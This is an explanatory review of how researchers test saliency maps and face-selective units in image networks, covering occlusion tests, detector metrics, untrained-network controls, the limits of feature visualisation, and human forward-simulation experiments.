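When a map highlights a real face, researchers can check whether the face matters by changing it and measuring the model's output. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across photographs and recorded the probability of the correct category at each position. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply, so a map that highlighted the face would have been right. When the face was covered but the ball in the same picture was still visible, the network's top prediction was "tennis ball".

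Another of their photographs included faces and a dog. The channel with the strongest response in the fifth layer picked out the faces, but covering the dog impaired the classification most. Someone who looked only at that channel might have wrongly concluded that the classification depended on the faces.

Grad-CAM maps match the effect of covering patches of an image on the model's output better than guided backpropagation maps do, though not closely. Over 2,510 images, Selvaraju and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation.

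The Grad-CAM paper also gives an example in which highlighted faces were a useful clue. The researchers trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 photographs of each from an image search. It reached 82% accuracy on a separate test set, but often mistook female doctors for nurses and male nurses for doctors. Grad-CAM highlighted people's faces and hairstyles. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers included more female doctors and male nurses, while keeping the number of images the same, accuracy rose to 90% on a more balanced test set. The improvement supports the suspicion that the network had been using gender, but it doesn't show whether the cue was the face, the hair or something else that differed between the men and women in the photographs.

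Covering parts of the image could narrow this down. Suppose the network gives a photograph a "doctor" probability of 0.80, which falls to 0.45 when the face is covered but only to 0.78 when an equal area of wall is covered. Something in the face region then matters to the prediction. If scrambling the eyes, nose and mouth within that region leaves the probability near 0.80, the network probably uses colour or texture more than the arrangement of the features. Replacing a man's face with a woman's, while keeping the hair and coat the same, would test the gender explanation.

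These tests also have weaknesses. A grey square is itself an unusual object that may disrupt the network's prediction, so Binder and colleagues used blurred patches instead. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, a 2026 case study of breast scans, notes that results depend on the size of the altered patches, what replaces them, and whether researchers measure the predicted category or the correct one. An image may also contain two clues that are each enough for the prediction, such as a face and a stethoscope. Covering only one might then change little, even though the network uses both.

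Researchers can automate the procedure for a whole map. In a deletion test, they remove pixels in order from the highest score to the lowest and record how quickly the output falls. An insertion test starts with a blurred image and restores the highest-scoring pixels first. The two applied papers from 2026 ran both tests on 200 images and compared the maps with random ones. *Saliency-R1* (2026) runs a simpler test on a model that answers questions about images. It adds noise to the foreground or the background and compares the loss of accuracy. Average results across many images help researchers choose a saliency method, but a claim about a person's face in one photograph still needs a test on that photograph.

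## Units labelled as face detectors and how the labels were tested

Labelling a unit a face detector implies a prediction about how it will respond to any image, not just its feature visualisation. Researchers have tested that prediction for a few well-known units, mostly by measuring their activations for real photographs. Faces did affect these units' activations, but "face" was often too broad or too narrow a label, and the only unit with a measured error rate made many mistakes.

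### A face unit learned from unlabelled video

In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (2011), Le, Ranzato and colleagues trained a network on unlabelled frames, one from each of 10 million YouTube videos. The network learned to reconstruct each frame from its activations, with a penalty that kept most activations low.

The researchers then searched the trained network for a unit that could separate faces from other images. The test set of 37,000 images combined 13,026 faces from a standard collection with a random selection from ImageNet. For each unit, they tried 20 activation thresholds and kept the most accurate one. They also tested several alternatives for comparison.

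| What made the classification | Images classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Answering "no face" every time | 64.8% |
| Best unit in the same network with random weights | 67.0% |
| Best unit in the first layer | 71.0% |
| Best unit after training without faces | 72.5% |
| Best of 100,000 training patches used as simple templates | 74.0% |
| Best unit after ordinary training | 81.7% |

Choosing the best of many units on the same images used to score it inflates its score. But Le and colleagues chose the best unit from an untrained network with random weights in the same way, and it was barely more accurate than answering "no face" every time, although researchers have since reported face-selective units in other untrained networks. When Le and colleagues removed every training frame in which a face-detection program found a face, accuracy fell to about the level of the simple templates, so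 the unit's advantage depended on the faces in the training data.

The feature visualisation of this unit looked like a blurred face. The optimisation limited only the overall strength of the image and used no learned generator, so the face probably did not come from an image prior. Le and colleagues had already picked out and labelled the unit based on its accuracy, and the picture confirmed that label.

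The researchers tested how well the unit tolerated changes by shifting and resizing ten face images and using ten series of photographs of turning heads. They judged the average response to be robust to shifting, resizing and turning, which is evidence against a fixed template that works only at one position and angle. However, ten faces is a small sample, and they did not test scrambled faces, so the unit may have responded more to eyes or skin than to the arrangement of a face. The faces and the other images also came from different collections, so differences in framing may have helped the unit tell them apart.

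An accuracy of 81.7% means about 6,800 mistakes in 37,000 images. More than a third of the test images were faces, but the face-detection program found faces in fewer than 3% of small patches taken at random from the training frames. If the unit were right 81.7% of the time both on patches with faces and on patches without them, and 300 of 10,000 patches contained a face, it would respond to about 245 of the faces and to about 1,775 patches without one. The unit's responses would carry some information about faces, but only about one in eight would be to a face.

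The network's best units for cat faces and human bodies were less accurate, at about 75% and 77% on tests with the same proportion of positive images. Le and colleagues published images optimised to activate each of these units, but such images don't show how often a unit is wrong.

### Cats, lions and drawings

Yosinski and colleagues used a webcam to find a face channel, number 151. The nine training images that activated it most all showed human faces, so from dataset examples alone they would have labelled it a human face detector. That label would have been too narrow, because the channel also responded to a cat and to lions. They also report that it kept responding to faces despite changes in size, pose, lighting and surroundings, but this was an informal exploration, and they did not count how many faces the channel missed or how many other things activated it.

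The dog-face channel that also responded to flowers had no flowers among its top nine training images, but its optimised images contained traces of them. Yosinski and colleagues recommend using optimised images and live tests together.

A label can also be too broad. Goh and colleagues describe unit 483 of Inception v1 (also called GoogLeNet) as a generic person detector. It responds to photographs of people's faces but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text. Someone who saw a face in its visualisation and labelled it "face" might expect it to respond to a cartoon. Goh and colleagues include the unit for comparison with units in CLIP, and they give examples but no error rates.

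### How accurate a detector has to be

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) argue in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* that researchers have used the word "detector" too freely. They mainly tested AlexNet, a network nearly identical to the one Yosinski and colleagues explored, using 721,536 photographs that AlexNet had classified correctly.

One common measure, precision, takes the 60 images that activate a unit most and asks what share of them belong to one class. Earlier researchers had called a unit a detector if the share was above 75%, and one "lamp detector" scored 84%. But this measure ignores every lamp outside the top 60. Another measure compares averages:

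(μ_A − μ_other) / (μ_A + μ_other),

where μ_A is the unit's mean activation for class A and μ_other is its mean for everything else. If the means are 3 and 1, the index is 0.5, even if many individual images from other classes activate the unit more than many images from class A.

Gale and colleagues preferred to count both kinds of mistake. Recall is the share of a class that activates the unit above a threshold, and specificity is the share of all other images that stay below it. They combined these as

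informedness = recall + specificity − 1,

which is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that does no better than chance. For each unit, they chose the class and threshold that made this number largest. Even the most selective units missed many members of the class, responded to many other images, or both. The same was true of units in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet that other researchers had labelled as object detectors. Some of those labels came from a method with a low bar. It compares the area of an image where a unit is active with the area that a labelled object covers, and accepts the label if the overlap is more than 4% of the two areas combined.

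Gale and colleagues conclude that the hidden layers of such networks do not learn object detectors. This is convincing for labels such as "lamp detector", but it leaves open whether channel 151 detects faces, because "face" is not an ImageNet class. Even a perfect face detector would score badly for every class, since it would respond to faces in photographs from many classes rather than to any class as a whole. A fair test would require someone to mark the faces in the photographs first.

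### Units for particular people

In CLIP, the label "face" can be both too broad and too narrow for the same unit. Goh and colleagues found a unit for Donald Trump in every version of the model that they examined. It responds to photographs, caricatures and effigies of him, and also to his slogans and campaign hats. A faceted visualisation steered towards faces could show a man's face, even though the unit responds much less to most other people and also responds to words.

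Goh and colleagues tested the label on images from the whole range of activations, not just the top:

1. They divided the range from the most negative activation to the highest into equal intervals.
2. They sampled a fixed number of images from each interval, which gave about 650 in all.
3. A person sorted the images into categories without seeing the activations.

Over 90% of the images with activations more than 30 standard deviations above zero were related to Trump. People who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon, produced weaker activations. Images about black and gay rights produced negative activations, but the sample contained only four such images. The researchers therefore searched the web for "black rights" and "gay rights" and took ten images for each phrase before looking at any activations. These images reliably produced activations about three to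 six standard deviations below zero.

Goh and colleagues point out that this method measures precision but not recall. The great majority of images have activations near zero, so a photograph of Trump that failed to activate the unit would go unnoticed among them. Another of their tests partly makes up for this by starting with photographs of known people. They searched for photographs of 11 public figures giving a speech at a microphone, discarded those without a clear view of the face, and compared the unit's median activation for each person. Because the setting was similar each time, the microphone is unlikely to explain the differences.

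In a study of a unit for East Africa, researchers labelled more than 400 images and found that flags, country names and other national symbols activated it most strongly. At medium activations, which are much more common, the unit responded mostly to people's ethnicity. An image optimised for the highest activation might therefore contain flags and words but no people, and a viewer would miss what the unit responds to in most ordinary photographs.

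The emotion units also respond to more than faces. One for surprise is active even when most of the face is hidden, and it also responds to written exclamations such as "OMG!" To test these units, the researchers gave the model a blank image, artificially raised a unit's activation in the last layer, and found that the model's score for the matching emotion word went up. This is evidence about how the model uses the unit, not just what activates it, though a blank image is far from normal use.

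Goh and colleagues chose these units because they were interesting. To estimate how typical the units were, they also sampled 50 units from the final convolutional layer. They judged 76% of the sample to be interpretable, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 64% to 88% because the sample was small. Another 18% responded to several unrelated things, each of which the researchers could interpret, and they could not interpret the remaining 6%. They relied on their own judgement of what counted as interpretable, which is a lower standard than the one they applied to the Trump unit.

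CLIP represents most of the people it recognises with combinations of units rather than a dedicated unit for each person. OpenAI also found no unit for San Francisco, although CLIP can often identify photographs taken there. If none of a network's unit visualisations showed a face, that would therefore be weak evidence that the network cannot recognise faces.

### Images that excite face cells but do not look like faces

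In a reverse case from neuroscience, cells labelled "face" respond most strongly to images in which people see no face. *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features*, by Bardon, Xiao and colleagues, used images evolved for single neurons or small groups of neurons in macaques. Nobody can compute a gradient through a living brain, so the algorithm that evolves the images works by trial and error. An image generator produces a batch of pictures, electrodes record how strongly the neurons fire for each, and the algorithm varies and recombines the pictures that produced the strongest firing.

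The researchers counted a neuron as a face neuron if it scored above 0.5 on an index comparing its average responses to faces and to objects. When both averages are positive, a score above 0.5 means that the average response to faces is more than three times the average response to objects. The index has the same form as the comparison of averages that Gale and colleagues criticised.

The evolved images excited the face neurons as strongly as photographs of faces did. One neuron fired about 26 times per second above its resting rate for human faces and about 64 times for its evolved images. Bardon and colleagues then showed people 39 images evolved for face neurons and 47 evolved for other neurons, along with ordinary photographs. In two of the six experiments, participants saw an image for a fifth of a second and then either said whether it contained a face or rated how face-like it was.

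| Images | "Yes, there is a face" | Average rating from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of faces | 94% | 4.9 |
| Faces redrawn by the image generator | 84% | 3.1 |
| Evolved for face neurons | 19% | 1.6 |
| Evolved for other neurons | 11% | 1.4 |
| Photographs of objects, excluding dogs | 1% | 1.2 |

The redrawn faces are an important control because they show that the generator's style alone doesn't explain the 19%. The generator cannot produce realistic photographs, but people still recognised most of the faces it drew.

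How often people mentioned a face depended on the question, as it did in the noise experiments. When asked for one word to describe the images evolved for face neurons, people wrote "monkey" 14% of the time and "face" 4%. When "face" was one of five labels to choose from, they picked it 44% of the time, compared with 27% for images evolved for other neurons. In another experiment, the researchers asked people to click on the mouth rather than an eye, because any small dark spot could pass for an eye. Clicks on the face-neuron images were much more scattered than clicks on real faces, but slightly less scattered than clicks on images evolved for other neurons.

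Bardon and colleagues conclude that face neurons respond to visual features that are common in faces, not to faces as a category. Among natural images, the neurons tended to fire more for those that people rated as more face-like, with an average correlation of 0.44, and this held even among objects. It did not hold for the evolved images, which produced some of the strongest responses despite their low ratings. Tests using only faces and objects might therefore never reveal that a neuron doesn't need a face. They still matter, because a researcher who looked only at an evolved image could easily miss that the neuron is useful for telling faces from objects.

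This fits Sharma and colleagues' finding that eye-like parts account for most of face cells' preference for illusory faces. The problem may extend well beyond face cells. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* describes most neurons in the visual cortex as responding strongly to images with little or no relation in meaning, such as a centipede, a truck and a bridge.

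However, the neurons were from monkeys and the viewers were human, and a monkey might see a face where a person does not. A group of neurons might also represent faces as a category even if no single neuron does. The comparison with artificial units is also limited, because their preferences are stable, as The Transmitter notes, while a face-patch cell's preferences can shift as the animal looks at an image.

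### Labels that rest on intuition

Leavitt and Morcos argue that a striking picture makes people feel they understand a unit, whether or not the picture represents it faithfully. They advise researchers to be more sceptical the more intuitive a result feels.

They borrow an example in which the optimised image is misleading even though the optimisation works perfectly. In it, a unit's activation measures how probable an image is as random noise, with every pixel varying independently around mid-grey. Grey is the most probable value for each pixel, so activation maximisation would produce a plain grey square. Real noise looks like static. If the values follow a normal distribution, about 3,200 of every 10,000 pixels will be more than one standard deviation lighter or darker than grey. A viewer shown the optimised image would label the unit "plain grey", although it was tuned to static.

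Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, complain that units often respond to several unrelated features, and that visualisations that haven't been hand-picked tend to be abstract and hard to match to any human concept. Dataset examples can also mislead. They cite researchers who found a compelling pattern in the sentences that most activated a neuron in the language model BERT, but the pattern vanished when the researchers switched to another dataset. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend studying patterns of activity across many units rather than individual units.

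Careful work on single units answers part of this criticism. Goh and colleagues combined visualisations with dataset examples, labelled images from across the range of activations without knowing how strongly each one activated the unit, and collected new images when a category had too few. They agree that the strongest activations are not enough to understand a unit, and they report units with unrelated meanings. A label that passes these tests is based on more than intuition about a picture. But they examined only a few of CLIP's thousands of units this closely, and labelling hundreds of images by hand for each of the rest would be slow. The missing San Francisco unit also supports Hendrycks and Hiscott's view that some information is spread across units.

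Even if a label passes all these tests, they don't show whether the network uses the unit. Leavitt and Morcos recommend committing to a prediction in advance. For a face unit, the prediction might be that switching it off lowers accuracy on photographs that contain faces, and that switching off more selective face units lowers it more. Researchers could then remove a face-related pattern spread over many units and see whether accuracy falls further. Neither Le and colleagues nor Yosinski and colleagues ran such a test on their face unit.

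## Pictures from untrained and altered networks

Researchers can closely test only some of a network's units, so before any test they need to know how strongly a face in a unit's feature visualisation suggests that the unit responds to faces. This depends on how often faces also appear in visualisations of units that do not respond to faces. If faces are equally common in both groups, seeing one is not evidence that the unit responds to them.

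### How much a face should count

Statisticians measure the strength of such evidence with a likelihood ratio:

LR = P(face in picture | unit responds to faces) / P(face in picture | unit does not).

The vertical bar means "given that". The denominator is the false-face rate. Multiplying the odds that a unit responds to faces by the ratio gives the new odds after a face has appeared in its picture.

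In this invented example, a network has 1,000 units, 20 of which respond to faces. The visualisations of 16 of those 20 (80%) look like faces. The rows differ only in the false-face rate among the other 980 units.

| False-face rate | Likelihood ratio | Face pictures from the 20 face units | Face pictures from the other 980 | Chance that a unit with a face picture responds to faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
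| 1% | 80 | 16 | about 10 | 62% |
| 10% | 8 | 16 | 98 | 14% |
| 40% | 2 | 16 | 392 | 4% |
| 80% | 1 | 16 | 784 | 2% |

Before anyone sees a picture, the odds are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. A ratio of 8 raises them to 8 to 49, a chance of about 14%. The 16 correct pictures are the same in every row, and each may look just as convincing. A viewer cannot work out the false-face rate by studying one picture more closely. Making more pictures of the same unit may not help either, because an image prior that favours faces can put a face in every picture.

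In neuroscience, *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features* gives a rough idea of a weak ratio. People reported a face 19% of the time for images evolved for face neurons and 11% for images evolved for other neurons, a ratio of about 1.7. Bladon and Bent's pictures for predicted brain regions suggest a much higher ratio, since facial features appeared in all five runs for the face area and in none of the other 30 runs. But with only 30 runs, the true rate of false faces could still be nearly 10%.

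To measure the rate for a network's units, researchers need pictures of units that do not respond to faces. Pictures from an untrained network may not qualify, because some of its units respond to faces even though the network has never learned anything about them.

### Face-selective units without training

Baek, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, gave AlexNet random weights and removed the layers that classify images. The last remaining layer had 256 channels, each with 13 by 13 positions. The researchers counted each position in each channel as a separate unit, for a total of 43,264.

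The images shown to the network were greyscale pictures of faces, scrambled faces, hands, horns, flowers and chairs, with 200 from each category. The categories were similar in brightness, contrast, size and position. A unit counted as face-selective if it responded significantly more to faces than to any non-face category (P < 0.001). Across 100 random networks, an average of 250 units met this criterion, or about 0.6% of the layer. The first two layers had hardly any face-selective units.

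These units also responded more to four new sets of faces than to non-face images. Turning the faces upside down, scrambling them or keeping only their texture weakened the response. When Baek and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the responses of the face-selective units alone, it detected faces nearly as well as one that used the whole layer.

The researchers then used two methods to make pictures that would strongly activate the units. The first was a form of reverse correlation. They showed the network 2,500 images, each with a light or dark blob at a random position, and added the images together, giving more weight to those that activated a given unit more strongly. They added new blobs to the result and repeated the process 100 times. The second method searched by trial and error through the output of an image generator trained on ImageNet. Both methods produced face-like arrangements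 for the face-selective units, and these pictures activated the units more strongly than the photographs of faces did.

The pictures made from blobs are better evidence than those made with the generator, because the generator could have supplied some of the facial detail itself and the blobs could not. Units selective for flowers also produced flower-like pictures, so the methods did not turn everything into a face.

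As a numerical check, Baek and colleagues correlated each picture, pixel by pixel, with the 200 faces. The correlations were higher for face-selective units than for units selective for other categories. But some resemblance was to be expected, because the researchers had used the same 200 faces to choose the units. A pixel correlation also doesn't show whether independent viewers would see a face.

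A viewer who saw a face in one of these pictures would be right to conclude that the unit responded to faces, at least in the sense that it responded more to faces than to the other categories. But they would be wrong to conclude that the network had learned to detect faces. The third step, from the unit's response to the model's decisions, does not apply because the network had no classifier and made no decisions.

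Untrained networks also have units selective for objects other than faces. In one analysis, Baek and colleagues found 465 units selective for faces, 772 for horns, 107 for flowers, 63 for chairs and 7 for hands. They also found selective units for 39 of the 1,000 ImageNet categories. Categories whose images produced more tightly grouped activations tended to have more selective units, with a correlation of 0.59. Baek and colleagues suggest that selective units are more likely to arise for objects with a simple, distinctive layout. Faces seen from the front are much alike, so a unit with random weights that responds to one will often respond to others.

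Training can strengthen or weaken this initial preference. After training on ImageNet with an added face category, there were fewer face-selective units, but they were more selective than before. After training on a version of ImageNet with few recognisable faces, the units were less selective, and the face-like arrangement in their pictures broke up. Training on the ordinary ImageNet photographs also reduced the units' average selectivity, even though many of those photographs contain faces. Finding face-selective units in a trained network therefore does not show that training created them.

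### Choosing from a large random pool

Baek and colleagues tested 43,264 units without correcting their threshold for that number, so some units would pass by luck. If no unit distinguished between faces and another category, about 0.1% would still pass a comparison at P < 0.001, half of them in the wrong direction. That leaves about 22 apparent preferences for faces. The expected number is lower still, because a unit had to pass the comparison with every non-face category. Baek and colleagues found an average of 250 such units, and the preference carried over to new faces, so luck in the choice of images is not the main explanation.

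Random weights give each unit arbitrary but real preferences, which stay the same from one image to the next. Among tens of thousands of units, some will respond more strongly to faces, just as others will to horns. With 200 images per category, a statistical test can also detect quite small differences. A researcher who searches these units for face-selective ones and publishes pictures of them has shown that such units exist, but not that they are typical of the layer or that the network is organised around faces.

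In a parallel case from research on numbers, Nasr and colleagues reported that 9.6% of the 37,632 units in one layer of a trained object-recognition network were tuned to the number of objects in an image. Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, applied the same test to an untrained network and found that 12.8% were. The original test had used seven images for each combination of number and visual style. When Zhang and Wu used 20, the share in the trained network fell to about 2%, and with 80 to zero.

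They conclude that the small set of images had created the effect, but that may be only part of the explanation. At the threshold used, about 1% of units should have passed by chance, far fewer than 9.6%. To count as number-selective, a unit also had to show no significant response to changes in visual style, such as the shape or density of the dots. With more images, small responses to style become easier to detect, so more units fail that requirement. Some of the units may therefore have responded to both number and style. Either way, the untrained network showed that the test could not distinguish a learned sense of number from the effects of random weights.

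A stricter study casts doubt on how robust face selectivity is without training. Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, examined 35 trained networks and 20 untrained ones (four designs, each with five sets of random weights). They counted a unit as selective only if its response to its preferred category exceeded its response to every other category by more than seven times the standard error of the difference. Selective units appeared reliably in the trained networks, but no untrained network met the criterion across faces, bodies and scenes. When they lowered the threshold to three, they found some selective units in untrained networks, but the units' preferences did not consistently hold for a separate set of images.

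Dipani and Ratan Murty say this contradicts earlier claims and conclude that training is essential for category selectivity, but the studies disagree less than that suggests. A difference of seven standard errors corresponds to a P value of about 7 in a trillion, so weakly selective units could easily pass Baek and colleagues' test and fail this one. The lower requirement, however, was looser than Baek and colleagues' threshold and would have let more units pass by chance. The separate set also contained new images of every category tested, whereas Baek and colleagues' four new sets contained only faces. The evidence for strong face selectivity without training is poor. Weak selectivity probably occurs, but researchers still dispute how well it generalises to new images.

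A face in a picture from an untrained network does not automatically count towards the false-face rate, because the unit may in fact respond slightly more to faces than to other things. Only its responses to photographs can show whether it does.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analyses of the time found places in its brain where activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that the analyses tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. With 10,000 places and a significance threshold of 0.001, for example, about ten would pass by chance even if none responded to the photographs.

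Méloux and colleagues argue that interpretability has the same kind of problem. They cite work in which saliency methods, classifiers trained on activations, and searches for circuits all produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Their remedy extends the reasoning behind the randomisation tests for saliency maps. Researchers apply a method to the trained network and to many randomised copies, score each result in the same way, and calculate

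p = (1 + k) / (B + 1),

where B is the number of randomised networks and k is the number that score at least as well as the trained one. A small p means that random weights rarely produce such a good result.

One experiment used simple classifiers trained to predict the sentiment of film reviews from the activations of BERT, a language model. Classifiers trained on any layer of the real model did better than guessing, but none did significantly better than those trained on 20 randomised copies of the model. In a similar experiment on parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only the middle layers gave significantly better results than the randomised copies.

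The test removed many apparent findings, but it could also miss real ones. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. A single random network that matched the trained one would raise it to 0.095, above the usual limit of 0.05. The negative result for sentiment is therefore weak evidence that training made no difference, especially as the trained network's advantage over random networks grew in the later layers.

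Researchers could use the same design for faces by making one picture for every unit in a layer of a trained network, doing the same for 99 randomised copies, and asking viewers to mark the faces without knowing which network each picture came from. If the trained network produced more faces than any of the 99 copies, p would be 0.01. This would be good evidence that training increases the number of faces in the pictures, but it would not identify the units that respond to faces, because some faces in the trained network's pictures could still be false.

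Méloux and colleagues themselves call removing such errors "a very low bar". They see the deeper problem as being that several incompatible explanations can fit the same network equally well, and comparing it with random networks doesn't help researchers choose between them.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found that automated interpretability scores for a language model's features were often similar for trained and randomised models, even though training had changed the features. Features from randomised models tended to respond to one or a few particular words or word fragments, while those from trained models became less tied to single words or fragments in later layers.

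### How a trained network processes its own visualisations

Random networks help to show what training contributes. Geirhos and colleagues used Inception v1 to test whether a visualisation activates a trained unit in the same way that photographs do. They used units in the last layer because each stands for one category, so it is clear what the picture should represent.

For every layer, they measured the similarity between the activations produced by:

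- two photographs from the same category, such as two cats
- two photographs from different categories, such as a cat and an aeroplane
- a photograph and a visualisation for the same category.

They put the results on a scale where photographs from the same category score 1 and photographs from different categories score 0. For example, with invented similarities of 0.50 for same-category photographs, 0.30 for different-category photographs and 0.32 for the visualisation, the visualisation would score (0.32 − 0.30) / (0.50 − 0.30) = 0.1.

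The visualisations scored close to zero through roughly the first two thirds of the layers. In those layers, photographs of cats were about as similar to the cat visualisation as to photographs of flowers or pizza. The scores rose only in the last third. Two other similarity measures gave the same pattern.

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisations do not explain how networks process natural images. They accept that a good visualisation might differ from a photograph in simple features such as colours and edges, which matter most in the early layers. The mismatch in the middle layers is harder to explain this way, because researchers had described units there as responding to parts of objects. Even the higher similarity in later layers does not prove that the network processed the two kinds of image in the same way.

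The conclusion is somewhat broader than the experiment, which covered one network, one standard visualisation method and only last-layer units. A picture of a unit in the middle of the network passes through fewer layers and might do better, but it is harder to test because nobody knows in advance which photographs it should resemble. For a supposed face unit, researchers could compare the activations that the visualisation produces in the layers below the unit with those produced by photographs of faces and of other things. If the visualisation's activations were no closer to those for faces, a viewer's impression of a face would be a poor guide to how the unit works.

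Geirhos and colleagues describe the check as necessary but not sufficient, so a visualisation that passes may still mislead. Görgün and colleagues' method would probably produce pictures that score better, but partly because it optimises for something close to what the check measures.

### Two units with the same best image

A better optimiser would not remove the problem entirely. Geirhos and colleagues prove this by treating a unit as a function f that assigns each image x an activation f(x) between 0 and 1. They assume a perfect visualisation method, which finds the images with the highest and lowest activations and reports both values. They then ask how well someone could use this information to predict the unit's activation for a new image.

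One simple rule is always to guess halfway between the highest and lowest values. The error can then never exceed

(f_max − f_min) / 2.

By the theorem, no other rule is guaranteed to do better. For any rule and any unit, some unit with exactly the same highest and lowest images and values gives the rule a largest error at least this big. The two units below, with invented activations, illustrate why.

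| Image | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised image, which looks like a face | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Image with the lowest activation | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Photograph of a woman's face | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Photograph of a child's face | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Photograph of a wall clock | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Photograph of a car wheel | 0.1 | 0.7 |

The two units have the same visualisation, and it is correct for both. A prediction of 0.8 for the activation on the woman's face would be right for unit A but wrong by 0.7 for unit B. A sharper or more realistic picture would not help, because the optimiser has already found the true maximum for both units.

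The difficulty remains even if the viewer knows that f belongs to a neural network trained in the usual way. The viewer cannot even be sure whether the activation for a new image will be closer to the maximum or to the minimum, which is a much easier prediction. Geirhos and colleagues find exceptions only under strong assumptions. For example, if the activation is known to change very slowly as the image changes, the viewer can at least make the easier prediction. If f were a straight-line function of a single number, its two extremes would determine everything in between, but an image consists of thousands of numbers.

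The theorem concerns guarantees, not how often trained networks contain pairs like A and B. Tests of face units in trained networks show that a visualisation can agree with a unit's responses to photographs. The false-face rate is one way to measure how common units like B are. The theorem also assumes that the viewer has only the two extremes. Activations for the four photographs in the table would be enough to tell A from B.

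Altering a network so that its visualisations show an unrelated picture, such as the Mona Lisa, can leave its accuracy on ImageNet almost unchanged (in one case it fell from 69.1% to 68.7%). Geirhos and colleagues therefore advise against relying on visualisations to audit a model that someone else has trained.

They generally advise using feature visualisations to explore a network, not to confirm what it does. They also recommend combining the pictures with dataset examples, although they note that other researchers have found ways to manipulate those too.

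Pictures can be useful for exploration even when they are weak evidence. In the invented network of 1,000 units, with a false-face rate of 10%, only 114 units would have a face in their picture. A researcher who tested just those units on photographs would find 16 of the 20 face units with about a ninth of the work of testing all 1,000. The other 98 would be false leads that the researcher would have to reject.

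## Experiments on people who use these pictures to predict a model

Two units can share a feature visualisation and still respond differently to photographs. To find out how often this misleads people, several groups have shown participants the pictures and asked them to predict what a unit or a model will do with a new image, a task called forward simulation.

Experiments on feature visualisations mostly test the second of the three steps, which goes from a picture to a claim about what a unit responds to. Experiments on saliency maps usually concern the model's final output, so they come closer to testing claims about what the model uses to make its decisions.

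### Choosing the photograph that activates a unit

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran the first forward-simulation experiment on units inside an image network. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a channel of GoogLeNet on one side of a screen, and nine that activated it as little as possible on the other. Two new photographs, one from each extreme of the channel's activations, appeared between them. Participants chose the photograph they thought activated the channel strongly, rated their confidence from 1 to 3, and then learned the right answer.

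Ten people who knew about convolutional networks took part in the first experiment, which covered 45 channels from nine layers. They were right 82% of the time with feature visualisations and 92% with photographs from the dataset. Without either, they were close to the 50% expected from guessing. They were also more confident with photographs, and their correct answers were about 3.7 seconds faster than with visualisations. The visualisations activated the channels roughly ten times as strongly as the photographs did, so a higher activation evidently doesn't make a picture more informative. This may be because networks process visualisations differently from photographs through many of their layers.

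A second experiment, with 23 people and mostly different channels, varied how many pictures participants saw.

| Pictures shown | Correct with feature visualisations | Correct with dataset examples |
|---|---|---|
| Nine strongly and nine weakly activating (first experiment) | 82% | 92% |
| Nine strongly and nine weakly activating (second experiment) | 72% | 91% |
| One strongly activating (second experiment) | 64% | 73% |

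The bottom row is the most relevant to published figures, which often show a single visualisation per unit. (The paper's abstract rounds this row's 64% up to 65%.) If people either knew the answer or guessed at random, an accuracy of A would mean that they knew it on 2A − 1 of the trials. That is 64% of trials for an accuracy of 82%, but only 28% for an accuracy of 64%. People's knowledge is rarely all or nothing, but the calculation shows how little a single visualisation helped.

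Ten of the 23 participants were experts, and they did not do significantly better than the others. In the first experiment, Borowski and colleagues had also compared channels chosen for their interpretable visualisations with channels chosen at random. They found no significant difference for either kind of picture alone, but a small advantage for the hand-picked channels when they analysed both kinds together. Neither expertise nor careful selection seems to change the result much, though with so few participants the experiments could have missed modest effects.

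### What a correct choice shows

Accuracy this far above chance shows that feature visualisations carry information about units. If people were only projecting their own ideas onto the pictures, as in a Rorschach test, they would choose the right photograph about half the time.

But a correct choice doesn't show that the viewer's label for the unit is right. Unit 143 of GoogLeNet responds to fur, although its visualisation suggests the tops of dogs' heads. Someone who thought it detected dogs' heads would still choose a photograph of a dog over one of an aeroplane. If a unit responds to pairs of dark spots and a viewer sees a face in its visualisation, the viewer would probably choose a portrait over an empty beach and be right, because a portrait usually contains two dark eyes. To expose the mistake, the experimenter would have to offer a choice between a face with closed eyes and a coat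 with two dark buttons.

Borowski and colleagues took their test photographs from the extremes of activation to give participants the best chance. This suits a test of how useful the pictures can be, but it also lets people succeed with a label that is only roughly right.

An experiment with line graphs rather than photographs shows the gap between predicting a model and understanding it. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, asked 200 people to predict how a simulated AI would sort line graphs into two classes. Highlighting on each graph marked the part that supposedly decided the answer. The researchers had built the AI, so they knew which part really decided it and could make the highlighting overlap with that part by exactly 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Participants practised on 20 graphs with feedback, then predicted the answers for another 20 without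 it.

Some people predicted the answers accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used. This finding came from an exploratory analysis, and the task used graphs rather than faces. The task also gave people no everyday knowledge to rely on. With photographs, they can use what they know about dogs and faces, which probably makes it easier to predict accurately while misunderstanding what the AI used.

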